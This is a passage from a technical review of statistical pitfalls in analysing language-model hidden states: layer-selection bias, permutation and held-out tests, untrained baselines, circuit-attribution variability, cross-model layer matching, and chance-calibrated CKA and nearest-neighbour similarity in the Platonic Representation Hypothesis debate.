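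Easy and hard questions differ by about 0.006 in top-5% energy, a tenth of the knowledge-conflict effect. Two checkpoints of one model could differ several times as much. On a fixed set of training examples, the model's top-5% energy started at 0.275, close to the 0.28 expected from Gaussian coordinates, rose to about 0.32 after 1,300 steps, and fell to 0.278 by step 5,000.

Jin and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that models develop denser representations of familiar material. But the hard questions often had several valid answers while the medium ones had few, so the slightly sparser states could instead reflect this ambiguity.

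Their mathematical account leaves the question open because it attributes the early rise in sparsity to weight decay, which they did not use to train these transformers. It is also about the mean absolute value, which falls when a whole vector shrinks, even if its top-k energy stays the same.

### Choosing a layer after looking

A researcher who measures a contrast at every layer and reports the largest one is more likely to mistake chance variation for a real effect. Suppose a statistic has no relation to difficulty at any of 28 layers, and its correlation with difficulty is computed at each layer over 100 prompts, with a standard error of about 0.1. If the layers were independent, the largest of the 28 correlations would typically be about 0.22 in absolute value, and there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one was significant at the 5 percent level.

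Adjacent layers have similar hidden states, so this calculation overstates the problem. A permutation test accounts for this similarity. The researcher shuffles the difficulty labels among the prompts, recomputes the correlation at every layer and records the largest value. After 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the proportion of these maxima that are at least as large as the maximum from the unshuffled data. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the hidden states, so the relation between layers is the same in the real and shuffled data.

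Chance of this kind cannot explain the main result of Jin and colleagues. With 10,000 problems, the largest of 28 independent chance correlations would be about 0.02, far below their 0.271. They also found the same direction at the last layer in several datasets and model families, which is stronger evidence than a peak found once. But a claim about which layer is best depends on the differences between layers, and two layers are too few to support it, even with a large sample.

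Selecting the best layer also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the true ROC area for separating easy from hard prompts is 0.70 at each of ten layers. If the estimates vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of the ten will average about 0.78. Each layer is equally likely to have the highest estimate, so an earlier layer will seem to beat the last one nine times in ten.

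Selecting the layer on separate data removes the exaggeration. The researcher divides the prompts in two, picks the layer with the best result on one part and reports that layer's result on the other. The two parts should not contain near-copies of the same prompt, such as one problem with different numbers, because the second part would then not be an independent test.

### Held-out selection in EEG models

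Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured how much the selection method matters in practice in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*. Their models process electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The effect sizes may not carry over to language models, but the selection problem is the same.

One study tested six models on three datasets, with both trained and random weights, for 36 combinations. At every layer, it averaged the token vectors, standardized the averages using statistics from the training data, and trained a simple classifier on them. It then compared two ways of choosing which layer to report: taking the layer with the highest test score, or taking the layer with the highest score on separate validation data and reporting that layer's test score.

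Jeon and colleagues found that choosing the stage on the test data raised the reported peak by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of the 36 combinations, the intermediate stage chosen on the test data seemed to beat the output stage, but the stage chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output stage. An intermediate stage kept its advantage in 11 combinations.

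Neither comparison can give a negative result. The output stage is one of the candidates, so the best test score is never lower than the output's, and choosing the stage on the test data cannot produce evidence against an intermediate advantage. The increase of 0.034 could not have been negative because the highest test score is at least as high as the score of any stage chosen another way. Part of the increase is luck in the test data, and part comes from cases in which choosing on the validation data gave a poor stage.

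The LuMamba model illustrates the second problem. On an Alzheimer's disease dataset, its best stage on the test data beat the output by only 0.006, while the stage selected using the validation data was an early one that scored 0.139 below the output. The test set came from only four people and the validation set had equally few recordings, so differences between individuals may have determined which stage was selected. Validation gives a fair estimate of how well the whole procedure works, but it can still lead to the wrong layer.

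Near-ties between layers also make the choice unstable. In one combination, Jeon and colleagues measured a trained model's advantage over its untrained counterpart as 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another, because several stages had nearly equal validation scores and the two runs selected different ones. Publishing the curve for all layers lets readers see such ties. In the first example above, readers would see that ten layers were nearly equal and would be less likely to treat the one with the highest value as special.

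### Comparison with an untrained model

The largest surviving advantage of an intermediate stage over the output stage was in a model that Jeon and colleagues had built themselves, on the task of telling which of two movements a person was imagining. An early stage reached an ROC area of 0.709, while the output stage reached 0.507, hardly better than guessing. The result was clear under both selection methods, and a natural conclusion would be that training had produced a useful representation in the early layers.

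The same architecture with random weights had nearly the same curve, so the early peak came from the design of the model's input stage, not from training. A classifier that used only the strength of the EEG signal in five frequency bands did better, at about 0.74. The recordings therefore contained the information, and the model's later stages lost it.

The equivalent test for a language model is to run the same prompts through the same architecture with random weights. If sparsity in an untrained model also differs between short and long contexts, the layer curve partly reflects prompt length and architecture. This is plausible because attention in an untrained model spreads almost evenly over the available tokens. When the context is longer, attention averages more vectors, and the result tends to have a smaller norm.

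A precise comparison requires several untrained models, to show how much of a difference comes from the random draw of the weights. In the EEG study, two random versions of the same combination differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. An untrained transformer also lacks the outlier coordinates that develop during training, so its top-k energies can be higher or lower overall. It is therefore useful to compare the shapes of the two curves and the gaps between conditions, but not the curves' absolute heights.

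### Unstable attributions to layers

Researchers usually address the limits of correlations with interventions, in which they change part of a network and see whether its behaviour changes. But the location they identify this way can also depend on the method.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much the circuit researchers find in GPT-2 small depends on their method. A circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that accounts for a behaviour. The behaviour here was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Earlier researchers had also looked for its circuit. The version of the model used has 32,491 connections. Researchers must decide how to score a connection, what to replace its signal with, how to measure the effect and how many connections to keep. Mahale used only options from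 published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's rules.

Of these circuits, 47.9 percent lay mainly in the early layers, 43.6 percent in the late layers and 8.5 percent in the middle. Two researchers studying the same behaviour in the same model could therefore attribute it to opposite ends of the network. If each picked one of these combinations at random, they would attribute the behaviour to different parts of the network 57 percent of the time.

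Much of the disagreement is associated with circuit size. About 86 percent of early-layer circuits belonged to the largest of three size classes, and about 65 percent of late-layer circuits belonged to the smallest. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the attributions differed in 27 percent of pairs, compared with 38 percent for random sets of connections of equal size. The methods therefore provide some information about location, but not enough to make a single result dependable.

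The measure used to judge a circuit had the most influence on the disagreement, while the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, had almost none. For a fuller description that included the circuit's size class, fixing the measure lowered the rate of disagreement from 73 to 59 percent, and fixing the seed lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Collecting more prompts would therefore not have solved the problem. Another reasonable method can reverse a layer attribution even when a large sample gives it a narrow error bar.

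Agreement between descriptions can be just as uninformative. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections received the same description, but so did random sets of that size, because sets that large included connections in every part of the network.

The study covers one small model and one task. The percentages also depend on which combinations passed the size rule. One way of judging circuits supplied 52 percent of the final set, although the design gave it 25 percent. The split between early and late layers therefore doesn't estimate what a typical researcher would find, but it does show that a location based on a single method needs confirmation by at least one other.

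### Readable, largest and causal

Claims about where a model responds to difficulty often combine three separate questions, whose answers can be three different layers. The first is where the difference between the groups is readable, meaning that a classifier can separate them. The second is where the difference is largest on the chosen measure. The third is where the difference originates, meaning which layer's update creates it.

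Suppose block 6 adds 1 to a coordinate for hard prompts and nothing for easy ones. Block 20 reads this coordinate and adds another 5 for hard prompts, together with unrelated variation. No other block changes the coordinate.

| | Layers 6 to 19 | From layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the groups | 1 | 6 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 0.2 | 2 |
| Standardized difference | 5 | 3 |

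The difference between the groups is largest in raw units from layer 20 onwards, but the groups are easiest to distinguish in layers 6 to 19. The difference originates in block 6, since removing that block's update eliminates it at every layer, while removing block 20's update only reduces the final difference from 6 to 1. If a later block computes the answer from other coordinates, the difference has no effect on the answer, even if it is easy to read from the activations.

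The residual stream makes this confusion likely because later states retain what earlier blocks added unless something cancels it. A classifier that succeeds at layer 20 may be using information that layer 6 added. It may even be using information that was already in the input, as in the EEG model, where frequency bands in the recordings carried the information before the model processed them.

Jin and colleagues report where a difference is largest among the layers and measures they tested. Their results are consistent with the last block responding to difficulty, but also with an earlier block having an effect that becomes visible in top-k energy only when later updates remove a large outlier coordinate.

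Exchanging updates between prompts could separate these explanations. The knowledge-conflict pairs suit this test because the two prompts in each pair differ by only a few words. For each pair, the researcher runs the contradictory prompt but replaces one block's update at the last token with the same block's update from the agreeing prompt. If the difference of 0.06 in top-5% energy disappears, that block is necessary for the difference. Repeating the exchange for every block gives a curve of each block's causal effect to plot beside the curve of top-5% energy.

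The exchange should swap only one block's update, not the whole hidden state. In the last layer, the last token's state alone determines the next-token prediction, so replacing that whole state always transfers the other prompt's prediction, even if the last block contributed nothing. Swapping whole states would therefore make the last layer seem important in any model and on any task.

Controls are necessary here too. Exchanging updates between two contradictory prompts shows how much the intervention disturbs the state. Replacing an update with its average over many prompts, rather than with the matched prompt's update, shows whether the location depends on the choice of replacement. Mahale found that such choices can move a result from early to late layers, so the researcher should make them before looking at the curves.

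Even a stable causal curve for top-5% energy would not show that sparsity affects accuracy. Testing that would require changing a state's sparsity without changing the information it contains, then counting correct answers. This is difficult because the same coordinates determine both the sparsity and the information. Reducing a large coordinate makes the state less sparse, but it also reduces that coordinate's contribution to the next token's scores and changes the divisor in the final norm. Comparing the results with those of equally large changes that leave top-5% energy the same would help separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of disturbing the state in general.

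## Comparing models that differ in width and depth

The sign of a contrast can depend on the layer, so a comparison between two models depends on which of their layers a researcher pairs. Models of different width are also harder to compare because some similarity measures give high scores to unrelated hidden states, and these scores rise with width whatever units the researcher uses.

### Matching layers

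A researcher can pair layers that have the same index, the same relative depth (layer index divided by number of layers) or the same distance from the output. The table shows which layer of a 48-layer model each rule pairs with a given layer of a 12-layer model.

| Layer in the 12-layer model | Same index | Same relative depth | Same distance from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 39 |
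| 6 | 6 | 24 | 42 |
| 9 | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| 12 | 12 | 48 | 48 |

In a comparison of a 12-layer model with a 48-layer one, matching layers by index pairs the small model's layer 6 with an early layer of the large model and never uses the large model's last 36 layers. Matching by distance from the output pairs it with a late layer and never uses the first 36. Matching by relative depth pairs it with a middle layer and covers both models from end to end, but it uses only every fourth layer of the large one. Interpolating the small model's curve fills the gaps but blurs abrupt changes, such as a massive activation that appears at one layer.

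Wolfram and Schein (2025) provide the broadest evidence for matching layers by relative depth in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. At every layer, they found each text's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity between last-token states. Layers at similar relative depths in two models shared more neighbours than other layers did, and this pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models. Distant layers of the same model tended to have different neighbours, so obviously similar texts alone do not explain the agreement between models.

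For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours, and layers 30 and 40 shared six. Two random sets of ten would share about 0.05 neighbours on average. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so the relative depths in the first pair are 0.31 and 0.48. The layers in each pair are the same distance from the output, 22 layers in the first pair and 2 in the second. These two examples come from a single text and may not be the best-matching layers, but they show how loose "similar depth" can be. Wolfram and Schein describe a shared progression that each architecture stretches or squeezes.

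*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* used linear maps to predict the hidden states of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one. The models had the same vocabulary but were trained separately. Layers at the same relative depth mapped best to each other, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar processing over more layers. Both models come from one developer, so the result may not extend to different architectures.

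The last few layers could be an exception. The same paper found that in Llama 3.1 70B, each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply around the middle of the network and grows again in the last few layers. If this final stage takes a fixed number of layers across models, distance from the output matches those layers better than relative depth does. A three-layer stage would begin after relative depth 0.75 in a 12-layer model and 0.94 in a 48-layer one.

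Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used relative depth to compare Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They chose a depth of about 0.44 in advance, which gave layers 14 of 32, 14 of 32 and 21 of 48, and then repeated the analysis at ten depths. Their main finding, that the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best one for steering towards it, held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The finding doesn't depend on the chosen depth, so it can't show that 0.44 marks the same stage of processing in all three models.

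Matching depth does not remove differences in scale either. Sadeghi and Becker compared Llama and Gemma models of almost the same width. Among texts with the same label, they measured an average variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma (standard deviations of about 0.1 and 63 to 84).

The remaining option is to measure the similarity of every pair of layers and take the best match. This can work even when one architecture spreads a progression over a larger share of its layers than another does. But the researcher has to choose the match using separate texts and a different measure from the one under study, because pairing the layers whose difficulty contrasts look most alike would guarantee that the contrasts look alike. The researcher also needs to know how high the similarity scores would be by chance.

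### Two similarity measures

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' hidden states on the same n inputs. Let X be a table with one row per input and one column per coordinate of the first model, after subtracting each column's mean, and let Y be the same for the second model. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The calculation amounts to taking the dot product of every two inputs within each model, which gives two n × n tables, and computing the cosine between the tables. The score runs from 0 to 1. If each model had only one coordinate, it would be the squared correlation between them.

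CKA can compare models of different widths because its n × n tables are the same size for both. Rotating a model's hidden states or multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change CKA, so dividing them by √d has no effect.

Wolfram and Schein used the mutual nearest neighbours measure. For each input, the researcher finds the k closest other inputs in each model, computes the share of these neighbours that the two models have in common, and then averages this share over all inputs. The result depends on which inputs are close but not on how close they are.

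### How width raises the chance score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated hidden states have a nonzero CKA by chance, and that this chance score grows with width.

A rough derivation shows why. Suppose each model has d independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, and the two models have nothing in common. XᵀY has d² entries. Each is a sum of n products that average zero, so its square averages about n, and the numerator is about nd². XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about n, which contribute n²d to its squared norm, and about d² other entries, which contribute nd². YᵀY has about the same norm, so the score is about

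nd² / (n²d + nd²) = d / (n + d)

The chance score for nearest-neighbour overlap, by contrast, doesn't depend on width. The score is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models share. If the models are unrelated, each model's neighbours are in effect a random set of k from the other n − 1 inputs. Two such sets share k²/(n − 1) members on average, and dividing by k gives a chance score of k/(n − 1).

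| Inputs n | CKA by chance, d = 1,024 | CKA by chance, d = 4,096 | Nearest neighbours by chance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.0024 |
| 65,536 | 0.015 | 0.059 | 0.00015 |

With 4,096 inputs, two unrelated models of width 4,096 score 0.5, which a reader could mistake for substantial similarity. A researcher who measured 0.2 in narrow models and 0.5 in wide ones might conclude that larger models grow more alike, even though chance alone produces both values.

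Width also inflates the CKA of models that are similar. If matching coordinates in the two models have a correlation of 0.5, their CKA is 0.25 with unlimited data. With 4,096 inputs, the measured CKA is about 0.40 at width 1,024 and 0.63 at width 4,096. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed, whatever the true similarity.

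Real hidden states do not vary equally in all directions, so their nominal width can overstate the problem. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA when a researcher pairs the inputs of two models at random:

√(Pₓ · P_y) / (n − 1)

Pₓ and P_y are participation ratios, which here count the directions along which a whole set of states varies, not the coordinates in use within one state. For Gaussian data each equals nd/(n + d), so the chance score is again d/(n + d). If the states of a model of width 4,096 varied equally in only 100 directions, their participation ratio on 4,096 inputs would be about 98, and two such models would have a chance score of 0.024 instead of 0.5. A single outlier coordinate that accounted for nearly all the variance would push the chance score close to zero, but it would also dominate the CKA.

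### How depth raises the maximum

Many studies compute the similarity of every pair of layers and report only the highest. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues bound the expected maximum of M chance scores with mean μ and spread σ by

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. The bound holds even if the scores depend on one another, as scores from neighbouring layers do. Going from 144 to 2,304 pairs raises the square-root term by about 25 percent. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would rise from about 2.6 to 3.5 standard deviations above the mean.

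The size of this effect depends on σ. For CKA corrected so that its average chance score is zero, the formula in Shi and colleagues gives a standard deviation of only 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs. Sixteen times as many layer pairs would then add roughly 0.001 to the maximum. With ordinary CKA, differences in effective dimension between layers can have a larger effect, because they change the chance score, and a search for the highest score tends to select layers where the chance score is high.

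### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what the whole analysis would produce if the models were unrelated. For a study that reports the highest similarity over all layer pairs, the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the similarity of every layer pair and record the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the second model's inputs so that each input of the first model gets a random partner. Use the same shuffle at every layer of the second model.
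3. Recompute every layer pair and record the new maximum. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times. Gröger and colleagues used 200 to 500 shuffles.
4. Sort the K shuffled maxima together with T and find the threshold τ that cuts off the top 5 percent. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 values in ascending order.
5. Report (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the relation between the second model's layers. Recomputing the maximum is equally important. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated scores one pair at a time in simulations with unrelated layers, the maximum still rose with depth, but it did not when they used the full procedure.

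The last step rescales the score so that perfect similarity stays at 1. In the earlier example, the measured scores were 0.40 and 0.625 for the same true similarity of 0.25. With this many inputs, the shuffled scores vary so little that τ is almost equal to the chance average, which is 0.2 for the first score and 0.5 for the second. The calibrated scores are (0.40 − 0.2)/0.8 and (0.625 − 0.5)/0.5, which both equal 0.25. Subtracting the chance average without rescaling would have given 0.20 and 0.125, making the wider models look less similar.

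A simpler calibration would report only where T ranks among the shuffled maxima, as a percentile or p-value. Gröger and colleagues reject this because ranks do not measure how far a score exceeds chance, and they argue that a correction based only on ranks cannot adjust for a chance level that changes with model size. A p-value does account for the chance level when testing whether any similarity exists. But once T exceeds every shuffled maximum, a higher T can't lower the p-value. With 500 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. In their main experiment, all 204 pairs of models were significant at the 5 percent level and most had p-values at or near this minimum, so the p-values could hardly distinguish weak from strong similarity.

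The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the models were unrelated, every pairing of inputs would be equally likely. Grouped inputs violate this assumption. Suppose a researcher uses ten paraphrases of each of 100 questions. The 1,000 prompts are not independent, so shuffling them individually would make the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the groups, for example by moving all ten paraphrases of a question together.

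### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues used the method to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

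| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The nearest-neighbour trend was practically unchanged. The trends in the two global measures, which compare all distances or dot products, fell by about half. Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence largely disappears, but a correlation of 0.45 remains. The differences in capability come from only 12 language models, too few to rule out a weaker trend.

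A further test used a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs and compares their exact distances. At the narrowest setting, most model pairs scored no higher than chance. The models therefore had similar sets of neighbouring inputs, but the distances between those neighbours differed. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same distances between all inputs would also have the same neighbours.

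### Objections to the calibrated result

Two later papers, neither by Huh and colleagues, dispute this conclusion. Shi and colleagues object to calibrating a maximum over layers because the layer pair with the highest chance score determines the threshold, and that pair may not be the one that produced the observed maximum.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Best-matching layers: score | 0.40 | 0.50 |
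| Best-matching layers: chance score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highest chance score at any layers | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Maximum after calibration | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Best-matching layers, calibrated alone | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Similarity at the best-matching layers rises with model size. Calibrating the maximum similarity reverses this trend because another layer of the larger model has a high effective dimension.

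Shi and colleagues found such changes in real models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between language-model size and maximum CKA, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

For LLaMA-1, they predicted a drop in advance from the effective dimensions of the individual models. They also predicted a drop for Pythia, but it didn't occur. When they fixed the layer at mid-depth or the end of the network, calibration did not reverse the CKA trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

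The objection is well founded, but the evidence for a global trend is weak. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three sizes, so even a perfect ordering could easily arise by chance. The results also depend on how researchers treat outliers. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each hidden state to length 1. With clipping, and after subtracting the chance average, the BLOOMZ trends at mid-depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest neighbours. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92. A few large coordinates can therefore change the nearest-neighbour results, even though the measure's chance level does not depend on width.

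The two papers also report different results for the corrected version of CKA whose chance average is zero. Calibration should hardly affect it, and Shi and colleagues report that its trend changed by at most 0.06 in every family. Gröger and colleagues report that the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01. They pooled language models from different families and used capability instead of size, which might explain part of the difference.

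*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing local with global measures confuses a difference in scale with a difference in the information measured, because nearest neighbours record which inputs are related, while CKA depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two, the researchers built a global measure of which inputs are related. For each model, it connects all n inputs by the n − 1 links with the smallest total length (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links that two models share. After the same calibration, this overlap generally grew with model capacity. When the researchers also required the lengths of shared links to agree, the trend flattened at both the local and the global scale.

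The tree reflects less large-scale structure than it appears to, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 percent of the links that models shared. The other shared links exceeded chance in at least 93 percent of model pairs, but the study did not establish a trend with model size. The evidence for convergence is therefore strongest for agreement on neighbours and still unsettled for larger-scale structure.

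Even neighbour scores are comparable only at similar settings. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of inputs from 256 to 16,384 and kept the number of neighbours, k, at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. An input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger set, so two models are less likely to share them. When the ratio of k to the number of inputs was fixed, the overlap was nearly the same for k = 10 and k = 100.

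### Shuffling labels for a norm or sparsity contrast

The same idea applies to a contrast between two groups of prompts, such as the difference in norm or top-5% energy between hard and easy prompts, though Gröger and colleagues did not study such contrasts. The procedure is the standard max-statistic test, which they credit to Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's 1993 work on resampling. The previous section used the same test to find a p-value for the largest correlation over layers.

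The test statistic is the largest absolute standardized difference between hard and easy prompts at any layer of a model. Each shuffle gives a prompt the same new label at every layer. The 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima is the threshold for every layer of that model. If the labels made no difference, the chance of any layer exceeding this threshold would be at most about 5 percent.

The differences have to be in standardized units or another common scale. In raw units, nearly every maximum would come from the late layers of a pre-norm model because their norms are largest, and the threshold would be far too high for the early layers.

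With 50 hard and 50 easy prompts and layers that vary independently, the threshold is a standardized difference of about 0.39 for a single layer chosen in advance, 0.57 for the maximum over 12 layers and 0.65 for the maximum over 48. In real models, neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the thresholds for 12 and 48 layers would be lower. They can be estimated without a formula by shuffling the hard and easy labels.

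The shuffles must preserve the structure of the experimental design here too. If every hard prompt has an easy counterpart with nearly the same wording, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs. If several prompts come from one problem and share a label, the researcher should give them all the same label in every shuffle.

Two models do not necessarily differ just because a contrast is significant in one and not in the other. A largest difference of 0.60 would pass the threshold in the 12-layer model and miss it in the 48-layer model, although the contrasts are equal. Shuffling labels cannot test whether two contrasts are equal, because it removes the contrast from both models. To test this, the researcher can choose a pair of matched layers in advance or on held-out data, then resample the prompts with replacement many times, using the same sample for both models and computing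 the difference between their contrasts each time. If the middle 95 percent of these differences excludes zero, the contrasts probably differ at those layers.
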